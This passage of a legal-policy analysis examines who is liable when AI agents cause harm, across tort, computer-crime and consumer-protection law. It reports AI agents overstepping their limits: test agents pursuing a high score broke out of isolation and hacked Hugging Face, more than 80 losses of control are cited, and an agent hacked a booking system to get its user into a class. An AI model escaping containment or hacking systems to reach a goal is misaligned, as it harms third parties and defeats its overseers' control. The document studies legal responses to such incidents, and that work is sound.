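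*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that vicarious liability does not cover AI agents because it requires the employee to have committed a wrong. An AI system is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care, so it cannot commit a tort for which its developer could be vicariously liable.

A legislature could solve this by giving AI agents legal duties of their own, or by telling courts to ask whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a human had done it. The institute prefers real duties because it worries that constant comparison with humans would hide how AI systems differ from them. Rhode Island bill S0358 takes the comparative approach. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, it would make a developer liable to injured non-users when its model did something that would count as negligent or intentional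 in a person. Because many torts depend on a state of mind, courts would presume that the AI had the required one, and the developer could try to rebut that.

Under either approach, a court in the Hugging Face case would examine what the agents did and would not have to decide what a careful laboratory would have done. It would have plenty of evidence, including the agents' reasoning text, and OpenAI would probably lose.

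Under the employment rule, however, employers are not liable for wrongs outside the scope of the job, and this limit would produce strange results for AI. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a high test score, as OpenAI had told them to. An agent pursuing an unwanted goal that it had picked up in training would be more like the second bouncer, so its developer would escape vicarious liability for some of the most dangerous behaviour a model could show. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) accepts the comparison with an employee who acts for his own purposes, and also relies on strict product liability.

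It is also unclear who the employer would be. Yao recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. If the agent was anyone's employee, it was arguably Heyneman's, because he assigned it the task. Treating agents as employees could therefore move liability from the company that built the model to a customer who had no way to supervise the agent.

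Some proposals reject the comparison with employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a summary of a model bill under which an AI model could never be a legal person and its developer would be liable as a manufacturer. California has already passed a law, AB 316, that stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy alone as a defence, but a claimant who sues in negligence must still prove that somebody was careless.

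Ramakrishnan suggests a compromise within negligence law. When a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, the claimant could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had taken proper care, so this is a smaller change than strict liability. It would also make evidence easier to obtain, because a company that wanted to show its care would have to disclose its records.

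### Weil's argument and the objections to it

Weil's main objection to negligence in *Your AI Breaks It?* is that courts ask too narrow a question. Weil gives the example of a driver who runs somebody over in a large car. The court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. With an AI developer, a court would ask whether it had carried out the usual tests and training, but probably not whether it should have built or released the model at all. A company that knows its safeguards are weak can therefore avoid liability by following standard industry practice. Under strict liability, it would pay for the harm either way, so it would have a reason to delay a release until safety techniques improved.

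Critics fear that strict liability would deter useful innovation. Weil answers that liability slows a company down only when the harm it expects to cause approaches the benefits, which is when society should want it to slow down. This answer is unconvincing because developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. If a model helps a university find a cure, most of the gain goes to patients who never pay the developer, yet the developer would be liable for all the harm its model caused. Some valuable models might therefore be unprofitable. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, and Weil concedes that a court's judgment is hard to enforce against a foreign company with no local assets.

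Misuse raises a different problem, because the user is the obvious wrongdoer. Under the Rhode Island and New York bills that Weil supports, the developer would pay only if neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended the conduct or was negligent about it. That is fair to developers, but it leaves the victims of an anonymous scammer with nobody they can find and sue. The law on dangerous activities can be harsher. In 1978 Alaska's Supreme Court held a company that stored explosives strictly liable after thieves blew up the storage site to hide their theft. A court that took the same view of AI would make a developer pay for some deliberate misuse too.

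Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make it harder to decide whose model caused a harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill would keep the original developer liable unless somebody else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Since people routinely strip safeguards from open models, a developer would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. Weil thinks such a developer could plausibly be liable for a modified version, but sees no way to make it pay for less direct effects. He argues that Meta's release of Llama 3.1 plausibly helped other companies catch up, which could push the leading laboratories to rush. If one of those laboratories then caused an accident, nobody could realistically sue Meta.

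### When the developer cannot pay

Strict liability also fails if the harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and its testing creates a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion harm. A precaution that costs $400 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2%, reducing expected harm by $800 million a year. But because the developer can lose at most $20 billion, the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $160 million a year, which is less than the precaution costs.

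The developer cannot lose more than it has. The precaution would cut its expected loss from $200 million to $40 million, but that saving of $160 million is less than the precaution costs, so the developer declines it. The precaution would be worth buying only if the developer had more than $50 billion to lose. Economists and lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A richer company can deliberately get into the same position by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

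One remedy is compulsory insurance. If the developer had to insure the full $100 billion, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $200 million with it. The developer would take the precaution to save $800 million a year in premiums. If the developer's own $20 billion remained at risk above the insured amount, slightly more than $30 billion of cover would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile.

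Insurance encourages a developer to take precautions only if the insurer can check them and adjust the premium. If the premium were the same either way, full insurance would make the developer less careful, because it would save nothing by taking precautions and would risk none of its own money. Insurers may also refuse to sell full cover, particularly if one flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. Weil accepts that some risks are too large or too correlated to insure. He wants insurance requirements to begin no later than internal deployment, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* adds that they would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

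The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 offers another model. American nuclear operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator contributes up to a fixed amount. Liability ends when this money runs out. Suppose five AI developers each had to contribute up to $12 billion after a catastrophe at any of them. Victims could receive up to $60 billion instead of $20 billion. But the developer in the example would risk only $12 billion, so the precaution would save it $96 million, even less than before.

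If the developer spent $400 million on the precaution, the other four would save $384 million and the five together would save $480 million. The other four would therefore have a reason to inspect their rival and insist that it take the precaution. Nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but competing AI companies might be less willing to open their laboratories. Weil objects to the cap itself, which he thinks makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes.

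His own solution is to award punitive damages, which exceed the claimant's loss, after near misses. The award would reflect the catastrophe that could have happened. Suppose minor accidents of the same kind are ten times as likely as the catastrophe, and the precaution cuts their yearly chance from 10% to 2%. The catastrophe would leave $80 billion in damages unpaid. Spread over ten near misses, that is $8 billion each, which the developer can pay. The precaution would then save the developer $640 million in expected punitive damages on top of the original $160 million, for a total of $800 million, which equals the precaution's value to society.

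The result depends on there being enough near misses. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, the limit would be ten times that loss. Punitive damages do nothing about a danger that gives no warning, and in that case he would consider requiring a regulator to approve models, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

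A developer might also prevent the near misses without making the catastrophe any less likely. In the example, this would save it $640 million, and society would lose its warnings. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He proposes that the formula give heavy weight to how strongly the small harm is correlated with the large risk, so that a company would gain little from fixing something unrelated to the catastrophe. This is sensible in theory, but a jury would have to estimate a correlation that AI researchers cannot yet measure.

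Liability without proof of fault also gives companies a reason to hide accidents. OpenAI told Hugging Face whose agents had attacked it, but a company facing an $8 billion award might keep quiet. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite policy, which gives companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. That would encourage openness, but victims would be unable to sue and would go uncompensated unless the law provided another source of payment.

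Awards of this size would also face obstacles in American law. Most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer would not owe them unless a legislature changed the rule. Constitutional limits are harder to change. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, and in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. If a near miss caused $5 million of damage, the usual limit would be under $50 million, less than 1% of the $8 billion in the example. Punitive damages are therefore the part of Weil's plan least likely to survive in court, although they are the part that deals with the largest risks.

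### The CLAIM Act

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which concerns harm caused by AI agents, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, so a claimant would not have to be the developer's customer. Hugging Face was one such third party.

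How much the act would change depends on what a claimant must prove. If she had to show that the developer was careless, she would face most of the difficulties she already faces in a negligence claim. If she had to show only that the agent's conduct would have been wrongful in a human, as in the Rhode Island bill, a developer could be liable despite having taken great care. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley announced with Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, is a fault-based alternative in Congress. It would make developers liable for hacking if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

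Trahan published her text as a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill, so its terms could still change. In mid-October, Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

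## Computer crime law and the requirement of intent

Hawley and Murphy's bill would build on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. Security researchers have long complained that the CFAA is too broad, but it may be too narrow to deal with break-ins by AI agents. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face incident, they would read like an indictment complete with a confession. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would still not bring a CFAA charge under the present statute. Ohm and Bailey can both be right, because hacking offences depend on what a person intended.

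### What the act requires

The CFAA protects almost any computer connected to the internet. A person violates the act by entering such a computer without authorisation or, in some offences, by having permission to enter one part of a system and then entering another part that is off limits. The offences most relevant to an AI agent differ in the state of mind a prosecutor has to prove.

| Offence | What the accused did | Required state of mind |
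|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2) | Obtained information through unauthorised access | Intended the access |
| § 1030(a)(4) | Obtained something of value through unauthorised access | Acted knowingly and with intent to defraud |
| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sent code or commands that damaged a computer | Sent them knowingly and intended the damage |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Caused damage through unauthorised access | Intended the access and was reckless about the damage |
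| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Caused damage and loss through unauthorised access | Intended the access |

An earlier version of the law punished "knowing" access. Congress changed the word to "intentional" in 1986 to avoid punishing people who accessed somebody else's files by accident. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

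Victims can sue under the CFAA for damages or an injunction. They usually need a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing the damage. Hugging Face could probably show that much, and it has two years from discovering the damage to file. But it would also have to prove that OpenAI violated the act, including that it had the required intent. The act also bars suits for negligent software design, so a victim couldn't win by showing only that OpenAI built a dangerous model.

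### Where the case against OpenAI breaks down

Most elements of the (a)(2) offence are easy to find in the Hugging Face incident. The agents had no authorisation, they obtained information, and a prosecutor can charge a corporation. Intent is harder to establish. A company normally acquires a guilty state of mind through its employees, and the published accounts do not identify any employee who ordered the intrusion or knew about it at the time. The agents' reasoning text cannot establish the company's intent, because an agent is not a legal person. A civil case has a lower standard of proof, but Hugging Face would still have no human intention to prove.

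Some lawyers think the offence of recklessly causing damage could offer a way to avoid the intent requirement. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that OpenAI may have disregarded a known risk by running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. That could well be reckless, but under (a)(5)(B) recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that somebody intended the access. Copying credentials may not count as damage, because the act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems.

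The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite are limited because both defendants deliberately sent software to other people's computers, whereas OpenAI was relying on an isolated environment to keep its agents away from outside computers. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that he had written to enter other people's machines. It spread through university and military computers and crashed many of them. Morris said he had not meant to cause harm, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the government had to prove only that he intended the access. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let a car owner sue over the unintended effects of a software update that Porsche had chosen to send remotely.

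Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks this excuse works only once. He argues that after several break-ins, developers know what their agents can do and can no longer claim to be surprised by the next one. This is a good argument for recklessness or negligence, but not for intent. A construction firm may be almost certain that somebody will die on one of its sites over the next 20 years, yet it does not intend the death. However, if staff watched an agent break in and let it continue, a jury could infer that they intended the access from then on.

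A prosecutor might also try to combine what different employees knew. A federal appeals court allowed this in 1987 against a bank that had failed to report large cash transactions. At OpenAI, different staff had seen different warning signs before the attack. Taken together, these warnings suggest that OpenAI should have stopped the tests, but they do not show that OpenAI decided to enter Hugging Face's computers.

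In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order can change how prosecutors spend their time but cannot remove an element of the offence. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons whenever they reduce safeguards, since a documented risk analysis can help defeat a claim of recklessness. The record could also hurt a company by proving it knew about the risk.

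State law does not obviously avoid the intent requirement. The non-profit that sued OpenAI in September relies partly on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, but Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that state hacking laws also generally require intentional or knowing conduct.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and the CFAA came from a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can find and buy things for its user. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Amazon also objected that Comet did not identify the assistant in a way that would let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under (a)(2) of the CFAA and the California act, and a district judge issued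 a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided.

Amazon had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes. The Ninth Circuit held in that case that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter, even though users had shared their passwords with it. The district judge applied the same reasoning to Perplexity.

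The Ninth Circuit disagreed and lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the court based its reasoning on how Comet works. The user's browser communicates with Amazon, while the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, and that Amazon was unlikely to win.

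The judges had two other reasons, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. First, the act applies to "whoever" gains access, which suggests a person rather than a tool. Second, they relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and worried that a broader reading could make criminals of ordinary users. They limited the decision to the evidence before them. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case continues in the district court.

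This ruling helps OpenAI less than it might seem to. Comet's assistant acts on a user's instruction and through the user's browser, and it "cannot operate wholly independently", according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no outside user and started from OpenAI's own systems. A court could therefore find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, although OpenAI would reply that no one at the company did. If Hugging Face won that argument, it would still have to prove intent, an issue the Ninth Circuit did not need to decide in Perplexity's case.

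A harder case is an agent that commits a crime its user never asked for while carrying out a request. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. If this had happened in California and the agent worked like Comet, the user would have accessed the system without meaning to hack it, and the developer might not have accessed it, so the person who lost the place would have no obvious defendant under the CFAA.

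### Attributing intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argue that the law should hold AI programs to objective standards instead of looking for intentions in them. In practice, this means holding the people and companies that use the programs to those standards. A court might ask whether a company took reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that the company intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

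These options have very different effects in criminal law. Suppose two developers contain their agents equally well, but only one developer's agents break into someone else's computer. Under a negligence standard, a court would acquit both developers if their precautions were reasonable. Under strict liability, it would convict the one whose agents broke in. Under a presumption of intent, it could also label that developer a deliberate hacker, at least if it thought a break-in was foreseeable. Such a presumption would probably be unconstitutional in an American criminal trial. In 1979 the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the jury might have believed it had to presume that the defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his acts. Ayres and Balkin's main examples are defamation and copyright, where a defendant who wrongly loses pays money rather than going to prison.

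*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts keep the focus on human fault but use the AI's behaviour as evidence of it. Courts would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. They would then trace how the choices of developers, deployers and users contributed to the harm.

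Applied to the Hugging Face incident, this method would produce good evidence about safety, such as OpenAI's decision to resume the tests in July, but its proxy for intent is much weaker. The agents' determined pursuit of a high score shows what the training rewarded, but not that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to break into another company. Mukherjee and Chang also draw on the innocent-agent doctrine, under which an adult who gets a child to steal is guilty of the theft, but that doctrine requires the adult to have wanted the theft to happen.

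The method accounts for luck reasonably well as long as a court uses it to establish recklessness or negligence, because it focuses on decisions the company made before the harm. Hindsight can still distort the court's judgment, since a precaution that failed nearly always looks inadequate afterwards.

A simpler proposal is to extend the comparison with humans that the Institute for Law & AI discusses to crimes. Ohm's swapping of "employee" for "agent" has the same effect. Either approach would make it easy to convict OpenAI, but just as easy to convict a careful developer. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that experts on a congressional panel in October warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to developers. American law already comes close to this for companies, because federal courts can convict a corporation of an employee's crime even if managers had forbidden the conduct.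 On that basis, a corporate fine is easier to defend than a prison sentence for an executive who did nothing wrong.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Murphy's bill would hold people responsible for break-ins they did not intend. It treats operators, who run an AI agent, differently from developers, who build it.

According to MeriTalk's summary, an operator would be liable under the CFAA for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. This wording is odd because recklessness is a human state of mind. Under Hawley's own, clearer description, the user must be reckless. The man who wanted a fitness class would then not be liable unless he had reason to expect hacking and went ahead anyway.

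Developers that lacked reasonable safeguards could face criminal as well as civil liability, even if they only "had reason to know" that an agent could hack. That phrase is close to a negligence standard, which is unusual for a serious crime. However, a negligent discharge can be a crime under the Clean Water Act, and in 1999 an appeals court upheld a railway supervisor's conviction under the Act after a worker on his project ruptured an oil pipeline.

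MeriTalk reported that Hawley had earlier described a narrower version, in which prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes. A rule based only on actual knowledge would give a developer a reason not to test its models for hacking ability. Ignorance would be a much weaker defence under a "reason to know" standard.

OpenAI could be charged as operator or developer over an incident like the one at Hugging Face. It was testing the models' hacking skills, so it could hardly deny knowing about them, and the trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. This is a fairer test than strict liability because a developer with good safeguards would be acquitted even if its agents escaped. But the lack of an agreed safety code matters more in a criminal case than in a negligence suit, because a criminal law must give fair notice of what it forbids. Congress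 could reduce that problem by listing minimum safeguards or letting a regulator define them. Bailey has a more general doubt about amending the CFAA, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also seek injunctions against operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a CFAA hacking offence. This may be the bill's most useful power in an emergency, because a court could stop a dangerous test long before a jury reached a verdict. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or "face prison time". Under the CFAA as it stands, the maximum sentence for a first offence ranges from one year for simply obtaining information to ten years for intentionally causing serious damage.

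The senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026, and it was still pending on 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright. Hawley has more support from Democrats than from his own party. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the other Republicans at the September hearing stressed competition with China, and Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

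## Consumer protection: the FTC and state attorneys general

A company can violate consumer-protection law by deceiving customers unintentionally, whereas hacking law requires intent, which makes it hard to use against a developer. The White House also says it wants to rely on this kind of law. In late September 2026 Trump wrote that the Justice Department and "other Law Enforcement bodies" would "rein things in if we have to", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The FTC is the main federal enforcer. Each state's attorney general enforces a similar state statute, and during 2026 the states took more public action against OpenAI than the FTC did.

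### How Section 5 works

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company said or left out something that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

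A practice can be unfair even if the company never said anything about it. Under the Act's three-part test, the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the injury. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue an unfairness claim against Wyndham, a hotel group whose weak computer security had allegedly let hackers steal guests' card details. Guests had no way to check the hotels' security for themselves. The FTC could make a similar case against a developer that let its agents escape, if the escape hurt consumers or was likely to.

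An investigation often starts with a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony. If the commissioners have reason to believe that the company broke the law, they vote on a complaint, which goes either to the agency's administrative judge or to a federal court. Most companies settle and accept an order, typically for 20 years. The penalty for breaking the order can be more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook, for example, accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken that order.

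A first violation of Section 5 usually carries no fine. For decades the FTC made up for this by asking federal courts to order refunds or disgorgement along with an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision the agency had been using allows injunctions but not monetary relief. The FTC can still seek refunds, but the process is slower because it must first win its administrative case and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that honestly overestimated its safeguards would probably not have to pay refunds.

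Section 5 also fits badly when the victims are not customers. OpenAI did not mislead Hugging Face before its agents broke in, so a deception case would have to rest on what OpenAI told somebody else. An unfairness case can cover people who never dealt with the company. In 2010 an appeals court upheld a judgment against Neovi, whose website had let fraudsters create cheques drawn on strangers' bank accounts. Those strangers had never signed up to the site, but they were consumers and had lost money. The FTC sometimes treats small businesses as consumers too, though Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September, would be hard to describe as one. Its users fit the description better, but the only customer content involved was five datasets, so the agency would have to argue that tests like OpenAI's are likely to injure consumers in future.

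### When a safety promise becomes enforceable

Deception law can make a developer's voluntary promise legally enforceable. Suppose a developer that sells subscriptions to the public states on its website that it will not release a model until outside experts have tested its hacking ability. After a rival launches a better product, the developer releases its next model without the outside test but leaves the promise online.

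The FTC would start with the statement, which was specific and became false on the day of the release. It would not matter that few subscribers had read it, since the agency has brought many cases over privacy policies that hardly anybody reads. It also would not matter if the engineers sincerely thought the model was safe, because the company had promised to run a test, not to achieve a particular result. Materiality is harder to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but the developer could try to show that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality and don't think about hacking tests. A bank that connects the model to its own systems would care much more about those tests.

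The FTC would probably win this case. It would get an order requiring the company to tell the truth about its testing, perhaps with outside checks, but refunds are unlikely because subscribers received a working product.

The developer would have a much better defence if it had openly withdrawn the promise a month before the release. New subscribers would not be misled, although somebody who had paid for a year in advance might still complain. Section 5 therefore enforces a safety promise mainly for as long as the company keeps making it. Vague wording also helps the developer. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which a court could dismiss as puffery, the legal term for talk too general for anyone to rely on. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, a claim that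 is easier to test and that parents plainly care about.

The same reasoning applies to the accord that six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, promising "robust internal controls". Trump called it "morally" binding, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The companies signed the accord at the White House, not in the course of selling a product, so breaking it would not automatically deceive consumers. If a company told its business customers that it followed the accord when it did not, the FTC could bring a deception case, but it would first have to establish what "robust" means.

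Enforcing promises this way may lead companies to promise less. A developer that publishes detailed commitments gives the FTC more statements to check than one that publishes none, and a careful lawyer would change "we will" to "we aim to". Saying nothing still carries risk, because omitting an important fact can make the rest of an advertisement misleading, and a practice can be unfair even if the company has made no statement about it. Large customers may also insist on written assurances. But customers have little reason to demand assurances about dangers that mainly threaten other people, and a developer loses little by saying nothing about those dangers unless a statute requires it to publish.

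### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. A person with knowledge of it told the New York Times that the agency would examine both unfairness and deception, probably including harm from rogue AI systems. The Indian Express reports that the agency planned to send formal demands for information and seek testimony from top executives. At that stage the FTC had not brought a case against the companies, and *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that it had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow.

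The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. He said at a Reuters event that he avoids "anthropomorphizing" AI tools, and that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This reasoning works well for a scammer who uses a chatbot, but the agents in July did something nobody had told them to do. In 2024 Ferguson voted against the Rytr case, objecting to blaming the maker of a general tool for what users might do with it. His views are easier to reconcile with a case about internal testing, where the developer is also the user, than with one about misuse by customers.

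In 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page letter asking about its security practices, its handling of personal data and how it developed its models. No public case is known to have followed.

### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the case against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County. The state mainly argues that OpenAI broke the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act by marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing its dangers. The complaint also includes a public nuisance claim, as well as negligence and product liability claims like those in the private injury suits. Florida alleges that the free version has no age check and that OpenAI squeezed one model's safety evaluation into a week to beat a Google launch, according to Tom's Hardware's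 *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

Unlike the FTC, Uthmeier can seek a fine for a first violation. State law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains that a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, a standard closer to carelessness than to intent. The total can be large when a product has millions of users. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations, which came to $375 million at that state's maximum of $5,000 each. The same number of violations in Florida could bring fines of $750 million.

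OpenAI first contested which court should hear the case. One count relies on a federal rule that requires parental consent before a company collects data from children under 13. On 2 July OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that this count raised a question of federal law. Florida, which had expressly disclaimed any federal claim, called the move "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the federal judge returned the case to state court in September, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Altman has separately reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him personally.

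On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction lasting until the end of the trial. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), the order would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and third-party approval, offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, collecting young children's data without verifiable parental consent, marketing ChatGPT as safe or accurate, and using tricks to prolong conversations. OpenAI would also have to warn users at every login, and ChatGPT could not claim to have feelings or call itself "I".

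A party seeking such an order must normally show that it will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Uthmeier argues that he doesn't have to show this because the Florida act expressly authorises injunctions, so he only needs to show a substantial likelihood of winning. He also argues that the defendants already agree with him. Five days earlier, Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control of them. The defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to the motion as quoted in *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). But Altman's call for caution is not an admission that he deceived anyone in Florida.

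OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. A judge might conclude from this that no order is needed, though Uthmeier could reply that OpenAI can end its pause whenever it likes. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also wants state policies to cover the whole industry. The court had apparently not ruled on the motion by October, when the Wall Street Journal described Florida's campaign against technology companies in an article that Hindustan Times republished.

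### The California actions

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff treat a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition too. The state's attorney general can seek an injunction and civil penalties. Private plaintiffs can seek an injunction or the return of their money, but not damages.

At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he believes developers are legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks "during model testing and development" as well as after release. If courts agree, state law would cover internal deployment. OpenAI raised no public objection and told CBS News that it looked forward to providing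 the information and had already strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

The FTC and state attorneys general can subpoena evidence before they sue, which an ordinary victim usually cannot do. A subpoena does not punish the company, but Bonta's suit of 16 November shows how useful it can be, because most of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to his office had not been public.

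Penalties are a weaker part of the California law, usually capped at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, OpenAI's maximum fine for 80 of them would be $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, the maximum would be $44 million. Fines per violation can add up when a company has misled millions of people, but they are a poor measure of the danger of a single escape. An injunction would therefore matter more to OpenAI than the fine.

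Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the non-profit that sued OpenAI on 29 September, is using the same law. Its claim borrows California's hacking statute. It seeks an order that would stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission and make the company change what LASST calls unsafe development practices. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico that "somebody" had to sue once Hugging Face indicated that it would not, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

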